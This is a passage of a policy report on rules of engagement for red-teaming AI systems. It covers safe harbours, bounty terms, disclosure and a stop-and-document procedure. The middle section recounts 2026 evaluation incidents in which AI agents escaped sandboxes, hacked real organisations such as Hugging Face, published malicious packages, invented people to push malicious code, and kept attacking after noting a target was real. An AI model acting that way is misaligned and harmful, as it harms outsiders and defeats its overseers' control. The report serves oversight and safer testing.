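No developer fully protected people who tested for harmful content. OpenAI came closest, but only because it had widened its safe harbour in January 2024 after reading a draft of the paper. The new wording was still ambiguous. The paper's text lists Google among the companies with safe harbours, but its table doesn't credit Google with one.

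Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and not sue. Someone other than the developer would need a say in what counts as good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would hear appeals and reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended.

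To make the second promise workable, they suggest that researchers register their names, account keys, institution, topics and dates in advance. When a filter flags an account, the developer can check it against the register before acting. One suggested test for exemption is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. Southen, the only co-author listed without an institution, might not have passed it. Registration fits commissioned exercises better, because the organiser already knows who the testers are and can send the same details to whoever enforces the usage policy.

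### Does the Justice Department's policy cover AI testing?

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

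A tester who gets a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance has found a security flaw in the usual sense. Getting it to write a racist joke also exposes a fault that the bank will want to know about, but it puts nobody's data or access at risk, and a prosecutor probably wouldn't have to call it a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. She praised the policy's clarity for security researchers but said that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Longpre and colleagues likewise had to "generalize" the definition to fit their own work.

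The policy gives even the first tester only limited protection. It restrains federal prosecutors but doesn't stop the bank from suing her. It also covers only one statute, so it is no defence if the output itself is illegal to produce.

### The terms on offer in 2026

HackerOne (2026), which had pressed the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* in January 2026 as standard wording that organisations can adopt. The statement follows the department's definition closely but covers "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" rather than only a security flaw, which is broad enough to include the racist joke. An organisation that adopts it promises to exempt good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it, not to sue or report the researcher, and to make the researcher's good faith known if someone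 else sues.

The protection applies only to systems that the organisation owns or controls, and to research reported while its programme is active. There is no promise to restore a suspended account, so it provides most of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted but little of the technical protection. According to HackerOne, new programmes include its older safe harbour for security research by default, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne also says that adopting either one leaves the programme's scope unchanged, so a tester who sees the badge on a programme's page still has to check whether the programme accepts reports about what the model writes.

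OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for AI-specific risks. It accepts, for example, attacks in which text planted by an outsider takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards, are out of scope, though OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms. Applicants to OpenAI's private bounty for biological risks give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

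The announcement of the public programme contains no safe harbour. OpenAI had promised one on the page for its older security bounty, for "model issues research" that followed its policy. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) counted this among the few protections that went beyond security. A tester relying on such a promise should read the terms in force on the day she starts and keep a copy.

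Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also separates the two kinds of research, covering flaws in its websites and computer systems but excluding adversarial testing of its models. Its safe harbour protects people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. Someone who reports a jailbreak there doesn't appear to be covered by the safe harbour.

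Anthropic has a separate programme for jailbreaks, which people must apply to join. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted testers free access to a version of the model set aside for authorised red-teaming. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests. Testers try their jailbreaks on a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies.

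Two sets of promises to testers can also conflict. When Anthropic (2026) closed its earlier disclosure programme in May, HackerOne listed the programme as protected by the older security safe harbour. Under HackerOne's guidance on that safe harbour, an organisation should not decide alone what counts as good faith, but the programme's last full policy gave that decision to Anthropic alone. HackerOne's record doesn't show what applies to the bounty that replaced the programme.

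In early 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The 2026 terms are better mainly for testers a developer has invited. An invited tester gets an account meant for attacks and a clear statement of what to attack, while an uninvited one may get only an email address and risks being banned by the filters while she tests.

### What to put in the permissions

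The organiser of a commissioned exercise can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing a page or two of permissions. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, a guide for clients of its testing service, recommends specifying the third-party AI services involved and any restricted techniques, supplying test accounts, and opening a channel for questions. The permissions should also cover real people as the subjects of tests, which the guide does not address.

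**Techniques.** A complete list of allowed techniques would rule out the unexpected attacks that the organiser wants testers to find. It is more practical to allow everything inside the test environment except a short list of banned techniques, and to forbid everything outside it except a short list of permitted ones. The banned list should normally include flooding the system with traffic until it fails, deceiving staff, and breaking into buildings. Anthropic's disclosure policy forbids all three.

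**Other people's data and accounts.** Testers should use only the accounts they were issued. If they find a way into someone else's data, Anthropic wants them to go only as far as they must to prove that the flaw exists. Longpre and colleagues recommend that they stop testing, report at once and delete every copy. Testers should report before deleting, because otherwise they may have nothing left to report. A language model may also print a name and contact details that it has made up. Testers should not contact the person to find out whether the details are real, because the developer can check without disturbing anyone.

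**Real people as subjects.** A tester who gets a model to reveal a real person's address then holds that person's private data. A false accusation against a living politician stays in the logs and may reach the published report. Testers should use invented people by default, with planted records where a test needs private data. Some tests require real names, because a model may refuse to defame a famous senator but readily defame a local councillor. For those tests, the organiser should approve a list of names, bar sexual content about anyone on it, and keep the outputs away from people who don't need them. Team members can also volunteer as subjects.

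**Third-party services.** OpenAI's *Red teaming* page tells customers to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authority to test. For tests of agents connected to outside tools, OpenAI also requires bounty hunters to obey the third parties' terms of service. The pharmacy chain in the model scope statement can authorise attacks on its own website, but its supplier's filters may respond by suspending the pharmacy's account, which could also take down the live chatbot. The pharmacy should get the supplier's written consent and send it the test accounts and dates before anyone begins.

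**Automation.** The permissions should state whether testers may script prompts or have another AI model write them, how many requests they may send per hour, and who pays. Testers also need to know how automated reports will be handled. Anthropic's closed programme required a working demonstration with each submission and warned that it could dismiss false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI.

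**Doubtful cases.** No list will cover everything, so HackerOne's statement tells researchers to ask before doing anything it doesn't address. The permissions should name a person to ask and a deputy, and set a deadline for the answer of, say, four working hours. Testers may not go ahead until the answer comes, and they should get it in writing because informal approval will be hard to prove six months later.

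### Who may publish, and when

Most permissions to test come with a duty of confidentiality. Testers in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say publicly that the programme exists and that they are taking part. They need consent to reveal anything else, including the test questions, details of the filters and models, and any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI (2023) warned applicants to its red-teaming network that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or might stay confidential indefinitely.

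The best argument for secrecy is that some findings are dangerous to publish. A published universal jailbreak would help anyone seeking dangerous information, and the developer may not be able to fix it quickly. HackerOne tells clients that many AI safety flaws need a broader remedy than a simple code fix, such as retraining the model. Developers also have unreleased products to protect. Anthropic sometimes asks testers to attack filters that it hopes to launch later, and a leak would give attackers time to prepare.

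Outside researchers object that secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment. If only the developer knows about a flaw, the public can't tell whether anyone has fixed it. Feffer and colleagues often found this with models already in use. Longpre and colleagues add that unclear rules make researchers too cautious, so some share findings only with close contacts. Other researchers then can't reproduce the work, and warnings reach the public late. Longpre and colleagues' evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether.

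OpenAI replies that it has published many of its red-teamers' findings, and points to its blog posts and system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. But OpenAI decides which findings go in. The researchers accept some delay before publication. Longpre and colleagues would keep a flaw's details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. A developer could fairly answer that the 90-day deadline comes from ordinary software, where a patch removes the bug, and that a jailbreak may survive several rounds of training and work on other companies' models.

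That is a good reason to withhold the method, but a poor reason to hide that the flaw existed or whether the developer has fixed it. A notice that testers found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer repaired it in May would be useful to customers and tell attackers little. Permanent silence can also make other products less safe. Anthropic's terms, read literally, would require a tester whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model to get Anthropic's consent before warning the rival. For ordinary security flaws, however, Anthropic encourages researchers to report to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. The same promise for jailbreaks would let the rival repair its model without anyone publishing the method.

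An organiser can settle most of this before the exercise starts. The pharmacy's permissions might read: "You may say that you took part. Ninety days after you report a flaw, you may publish that it existed and whether we have fixed it. Keep the method confidential until we agree in writing to its release. If we refuse, we will tell you why. You may tell the model's supplier, your own lawyer or the authorities at any time."

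## What rules are needed when the system under test can act on its own?

If the system under test is an agent, a tester can stay within her signed permissions and still cause an attack on someone outside the test. Suppose the pharmacy chain later switches on the ordering tool that was off during its first test. A tester uses her test account to ask the agent to find a medicine that is out of stock, and the agent goes out of scope by placing a real order with a wholesaler that never agreed to a test. The rules therefore also have to limit what the agent can reach and specify who watches it and who can switch it off.

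In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The organiser set a task and the agents worked alone, often for hours. Most of what follows comes from reports by the organisations themselves, which had an interest in how the incidents were portrayed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model escaped the sandbox through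 an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Some inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI staff connected that activity to the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation.

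OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed signs and failed to act on them. Outsiders have reviewed only part of this history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of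 7 to 13 July, so the period they reviewed began after the decision to resume.

### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for several developers.

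The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the models had to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their safety training, but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

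In four of the runs, the invented target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It has since promised to monitor test transcripts more widely and check contractors more strictly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

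On 29 July, Irregular told another client, OpenAI, that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI describes another invented target whose name matched a real domain, and another test that was mistakenly online, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular replied that this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyber action, and that it had no open issues. The first part of the reply is fair because the path to the internet was open, which also means that a simple connection test could have found the fault.

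### AISI's open internet

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, by running seven models on them 122 times in all. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The developers' cyber filters were also deliberately turned off.

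In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so it must account for the other nine runs, out of 43 in which AISI used it. Most were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

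The actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The institute writes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. An organiser should recheck its own set-up whenever another organiser reports an escape, as Anthropic did.

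### Limits on where the agent can go

The briefing for an agent test should include a list of permitted destinations, and the network should block everything else. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and a list of the sites hosting them would have been enough for that. The institute is now building such controls, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

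The list must also cover services inside the organisation. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the package service, which had one. OpenAI now restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations at two layers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines, so that a single flaw should not be enough for an agent to get out. For the pharmacy, the list might contain the medicines database, a dummy wholesaler and a dummy payment page.

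These limits make a test less realistic, which matters if the organiser wants to know what a real attacker could do with the same model. Stored copies of useful web pages can restore some realism. OpenAI's new design lets high-risk tests use such a cached service but not a live connection.

### Checks before the first run

Before any agent runs, someone should try to reach outside systems from inside the test environment, and they should try again after every change to the set-up. Anthropic lists this kind of validation among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. The same person should look up every invented company, person and web address to check that none is real. Internet standards reserve some endings, such as ".test", for names that can never belong to a real site. Using them would prevent an invented name from matching a real site's, as happened at both Anthropic and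 OpenAI.

The organiser should also check that the agent can complete the task by the intended route. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on an improvised message board. AISI found a related fault in its own test, where the prompt in some runs wrongly implied that the only solution lay outside the intended scope. Impossible tasks give a persistent agent a reason to look for another route, and they are fairly easy to remove. They don't explain all the misbehaviour, though, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

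Between runs, the organiser should wipe anything that one agent could leave for another. OpenAI's agents left notes in the package service, and one of AISI's left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site, where later agents found and used them. Sharing notes is dangerous, and it also means that the runs are no longer separate measurements.

### A person who can stop the test

OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. AISI's agents were active for up to three days before anyone noticed, and Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts as they appear, so software has to screen them first and alert a person when something looks wrong.

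OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment already knowing how the incident unfolded.

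The briefing should name the person on watch and a deputy for nights and weekends, and make clear that either may end a run without asking anyone. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from a small research centre called tairc, includes the discovery that an environment is less isolated than expected among the events to plan for. It warns that without a stopping rule, the decision whether to stop falls to "whichever evaluator happens to be at the keyboard". Evaluators should report anything unexpected they see to the same person. One OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't appreciate its significance.

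The rules should also name who can approve a restart. OpenAI's engineers closed one route out on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. The approver should have to record how the agent got out, who tested the repair, and what other routes whoever tested it tried. This rule covers only the agent's actions, so dangerous text on the tester's screen needs a separate one.

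### Telling the people affected

Anthropic identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July and sent its notices the following Monday. By 30 July it had reached two of the organisations and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not told them. The models had taken credentials, among other things, so even a weekend's delay left the owners exposed.

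An organiser can decide in advance who will warn the people an agent reaches, and how soon, even though it can't know who those people will be. A rule might require a first message within 24 hours, even if the investigation has barely begun. The message would give the dates, the accounts the agent used and any passwords the recipient should change. The organiser should also warn the platforms involved. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify users the agent had contacted, some of whom AISI might have struggled to find alone.

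### Is it enough to tell the agent to stay in scope?

Adding a sentence to the agent's prompt takes much less work than building a new network. The AISI and Anthropic cases don't show whether it would have worked, because neither organiser gave a clear instruction. AISI thought models with safety training didn't need to be told to avoid attacking or deceiving people online, so it left that instruction out. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden text. Anthropic now thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

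The best evidence that instructions help comes from OpenAI. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Running the model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1% of that seen with the short, generic prompts used for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Because the software changed along with the instructions, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions alone.

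Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a large test. Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, about one in 23,500, were harmful, and they breached three organisations.

An instruction also works only if the agent recognises the boundary and respects it. In all four of its runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It then looked for a phone number, and for money to pay for one, to open the accounts it needed. Anthropic admits that a human would probably have realised by then that this was not an exercise. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had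 already broken in. Anthropic finds that model's behaviour somewhat encouraging, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The prompt should at least be true. Anthropic incorrectly told its models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat every real system they encountered as part of the exercise. The pharmacy could write: "The wholesaler at this address is a dummy. Every other supplier is real, and you may not contact them. If you cannot complete the order, say so and stop."

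Warning the agent in its prompt would spoil a test of whether it strays without a warning, which is useful to know before release. An organiser who wants to run that test can leave the warning out, provided the network would stop the agent from reaching anyone.

### One owner for a shared test

When a developer supplies the model and a contractor supplies the environment, both can do their own work competently and still miss a problem with the overall setup. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is also a sensible approach before a test. The contract should name one person, from either company, who signs the isolation check and can halt the runs. It should also require the contractor to warn all its clients as soon as one of them finds a fault. Anthropic notified Irregular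 on 27 July, and OpenAI heard from Irregular about its own incident two days later.

An earlier project shows how much easier this is when the target has a single, willing owner. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement but doesn't print the rules. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

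At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team kept testing and found a combination that worked about half the time. If the rules had ended the test at the first sign of a flaw, OpenAI would have received a much milder report. Agent tests should therefore halt automatically when the agent touches a system outside the permitted list, but testers who find a flaw should be free to keep testing the system whose owner has agreed to it.

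## What should a tester do when the model produces something dangerous?

A tester who gets a model to write something that could seriously hurt people should stop asking for more, record the minimum needed to find the output again, and alert a named contact. This rule is called stop-and-document. Instructions for a weapon, for example, become more dangerous with every missing step the tester gets the model to fill in and every person who receives a copy. Most findings don't need the rule. A tester who has got a model to write one racist joke can collect ten more and include them all in her report without putting anyone in much more danger.

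Such instructions are an information hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is most concerned with information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to threaten public health or national security. It cites al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which relied on articles in ordinary scientific journals, though the planned large-scale release never happened.

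An information hazard is true by definition, but language models also write plausible nonsense, and few testers can tell whether a biological procedure would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging this will take more expertise as models improve. A tester should therefore treat a plausible answer as true until someone qualified has checked it.

### The stop-and-document sequence

The rule fits on a card:

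1. Check the output against your list of triggers. If you are unsure, assume that it matches.
2. Stop eliciting. Send no follow-up question and do not regenerate the reply.
3. Do not try the output in the real world.
4. Do not copy it outside the approved platform.
5. Record the time, the model version, the conversation identifier, the category, and one sentence on why the output seemed dangerous.
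6. Alert the named contact at once.
7. Wait for clearance before you go back to the subject.

The briefings that OpenAI, NIST and Microsoft have published contain no stopping rule, so this sequence is a reconstruction whose core comes from software security. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, offers other agencies a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* covering outsiders who look for flaws in their websites. Under it, anyone who has confirmed a flaw or come across sensitive data must "stop your test, notify us immediately" and disclose the data to nobody else. The triggers for AI outputs and the practice of leaving the output itself out of the record are adaptations.

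The organiser should write the list of triggers before testing starts, because a tester looking at an alarming reply is badly placed to decide where the limit lies, and two testers would decide differently. Similarly, IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, asked NIST to recommend that companies developing powerful models have incident plans with thresholds for responding to dangerous capabilities.

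A tester should stop after one dangerous answer, because one is enough to confirm that a safeguard failed or was missing. Most people ask for clarification when an answer is vague, but a tester should not do so here, because the clarification could supply the missing dangerous detail. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of the US registry for government web domains sets a similar limit. It allows researchers to use an exploit, meaning a working attack on a flaw, only as far as they need to confirm that the flaw exists. The reviewers should decide whether the failure happens every time.

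Trying out a model's dangerous output could turn a test into an attack, whether the tester runs the code, logs in with a leaked password, or checks whether a shop will sell an ingredient. The registry's policy forbids researchers from using an exploit to take data or reach other systems. Extending that ban to physical materials is this report's inference, but it hardly needs a precedent.

Someone has to protect every copy of the dangerous output and eventually delete it, and a phone may automatically upload a screenshot to a personal account. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice suggests that organisations consider requiring researchers to return sensitive information promptly and keep no copies. Pasting the output into a search engine or another company's chatbot to check it also copies it. But the tester shouldn't delete the conversation, because the platform's log is the evidence.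 The organiser needs to make sure before testing starts that the platform keeps a log.

An ordinary report includes the full prompt and output. For a dangerous output, the tester can replace both with the conversation identifier, which a reviewer with the right access can use to find the original. The tester should also describe the danger only by a broad category, because a report on a possible misuse can give people the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, warns about these "attention hazards". For example, "biology" is enough in a ticket that forty employees can read, and the name of the pathogen can stay in the log.

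A phone call is a better way to alert the contact than a form, because customers may be able to get the same output and only the contact can lock the log or call in the developer. cph-sec's *Ethics, Legal, and Stakeholder Communication*, part of an online handbook, gives the same "pause and notify" advice for critical flaws. The call also prevents confusion among the people who monitor the system. A filter that Anthropic had built to detect nuclear misuse once flagged the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

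The last step on the card is to wait for approval before resuming, an idea borrowed from the requirement for halted tests in NIST's 2008 guide to network testing. The wait gives reviewers time to lock the log and keeps a curious tester from going back for another look. She can work on an unrelated assignment in the meantime. In a contest, the organiser should credit the finding from the moment she reports it, or contestants who obey the rule will lose to those who ignore it.

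### Four triggers

What the model produced determines how the tester should store it, who may see it and how quickly the tester should act. The table suggests how to handle four cases, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Stricter rules apply to sexual material involving children, because even a securely stored copy may be illegal.

| Trigger | Storage | Who may read it | First response |
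|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Isolated store, away from ordinary test logs | Two or three named specialists; for nuclear material, possibly only government staff | Within an hour |
| Working attack code | Isolated store, as text that cannot run by accident | Security engineers; then the maker of the affected software | Within hours |
| Private data of real people | Restricted store with a deletion date | The data protection officer and one engineer | Same day |
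| Signs of an actual threat to someone | Original conversation, complete and unaltered | A safety lead; police if necessary | Within minutes |

When a model writes attack code, the developer has to find out why, and the maker of the vulnerable software has to fix the flaw. The software maker needs the code but not the method used to get it from the model, so the contact should send it only the code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* recommends a good-faith effort to work with the affected company before publishing anything. CISA can coordinate the repair. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, analysts catalogue the report, study the flaw with the company, help arrange a fix, and try to give users time to install it before the flaw becomes public.

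A tester can't tell whether code works without running it, so she should report code that appears to attack real software and let the security engineers try it on an isolated machine. This rule shouldn't apply to practice targets. If her assignment is to see whether the model can break into a dummy server, she can record code that does so as an ordinary finding.

Private data is the trigger with the clearest precedent, because CISA's template covers personal, financial and proprietary information. A leak is usually less urgent than a threat to someone's life, but the organiser may have a legal deadline for reporting it to a regulator. Keeping the data to study the fault prolongs the exposure, and engineers no longer need the real records once they can reproduce the leak with planted ones.

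The rule for threats is entirely a reconstruction. A red-teamer might come across a real threat if a flaw exposes another customer's conversation about his plan to hurt his wife, or if an agent opens a real message while doing a task. Most threatening text from a model is fiction, and a tester can't investigate whether a particular threat is real. She should leave the conversation exactly as it is, since the police may need all of it, and call the contact. If the danger seems immediate and nobody answers, she should call the emergency services herself, and the confidentiality agreement should state that she may.

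### How laboratories handle weapons findings

Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes an early biology project from 2023. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, testing whether its model could help someone design or acquire biological weapons. The experts used a purpose-built secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement. Anthropic published its broad conclusions, kept the details confidential, and began a pilot process for laboratories to report such risks to one another.

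Microsoft also limited who tested for the most sensitive risks. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* reports that more than 20 Microsoft specialists tested the raw GPT-4 model before the company built it into Bing Chat. For national security risks, Microsoft gave access to a small group of experts in the field and interviewed them.

Anthropic left red-teaming for nuclear weapons risks to the US government. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) attributes the arrangement to the "unique sensitivity" of information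 about nuclear weapons.

The government couldn't share everything it knew with the people who had to repair the model. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a workaround. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, and then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels on these prompts, so Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

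In that preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It did less well on real traffic, wrongly flagging some conversations about Middle East news. But the collaboration shows that a developer can repair a safeguard without seeing the most dangerous findings. An organiser with a sensitive result can use the same approach on a smaller scale by giving engineers a description of the pattern and some harmless examples.

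The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out who should receive such results later. It has three tiers:

- **Public.** Anyone may see the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks.** Government agencies, other developers and selected researchers may also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat.
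- **Private.** Only those who need it for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency, may learn how to exploit a specific model.

The Forum would allow wider sharing of a specific weakness after the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. This is much longer than the 90 days Longpre and colleagues proposed for most flaws. The Forum's guidance reflects the views of its member companies, which have their own reasons to prefer silence, but the case for a long delay is also strongest when a weakness gives people a working route to biological weapons.

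The Forum's guidance is unclear about whether to name the model. It recommends naming a vulnerable model that is already public, so that outside experts can help to fix it. Elsewhere it recommends withholding the name of any model with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. A tester can't resolve this alone. Until the contact has decided, she shouldn't post that she has broken a particular model, even if she leaves out how.

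Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media or forums (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). A tester who finds one there should report the link and not try the jailbreak herself.

### Can a tester who stops early show how serious the failure is?

The main objection to having testers stop and document a dangerous answer is that they often can't tell from one answer how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's biology project supports this objection. Anthropic explains that causing harm often requires putting together many accurate pieces of information, so a single harmful-sounding answer is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The company estimates that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can really do in a field like biology.

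Later results support the same conclusion. In a small study that Anthropic reported in 2025, its newest model gave novices some help with planning tasks related to biological weapons, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Expert red-teamers with weeks of access disagreed about how much the model had improved, so a developer could reasonably question how much one alarming paragraph submitted by a volunteer shows. In CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, testers learned how serious two flaws were only because they kept going.

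However, an untrained tester who continues will usually produce a more dangerous transcript without much better evidence. She can't tell a correct step from a wrong one, so even after twenty answers the developer still won't know whether the steps are correct. It is better for her to stop and for a small cleared team to continue under tighter controls. A cleared team is one whose members the organiser has checked and authorised to see the material. In nuclear work, this may mean a government security clearance.

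The cleared team should start with a plan. In the method that the Forum attributes to Anthropic, experts first define the threat, the barriers an attacker would face, and diagnostic tasks that would show whether the model helps overcome them. Once the team has completed those tasks, it can stop, and it has no reason to collect every dangerous answer the model will give. An expert hired to test for biological weapons belongs to this team from the beginning. She could not do her job under the card's second step, so her briefing should replace that step with the plan's limits.

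Bounties can also measure seriousness by fixing the questions in advance. To test the prototype of the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic gave contestants ten forbidden questions about CBRN topics. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Together, the 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the challenge over two months. In its current programme, Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

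OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was narrower still. A contestant had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

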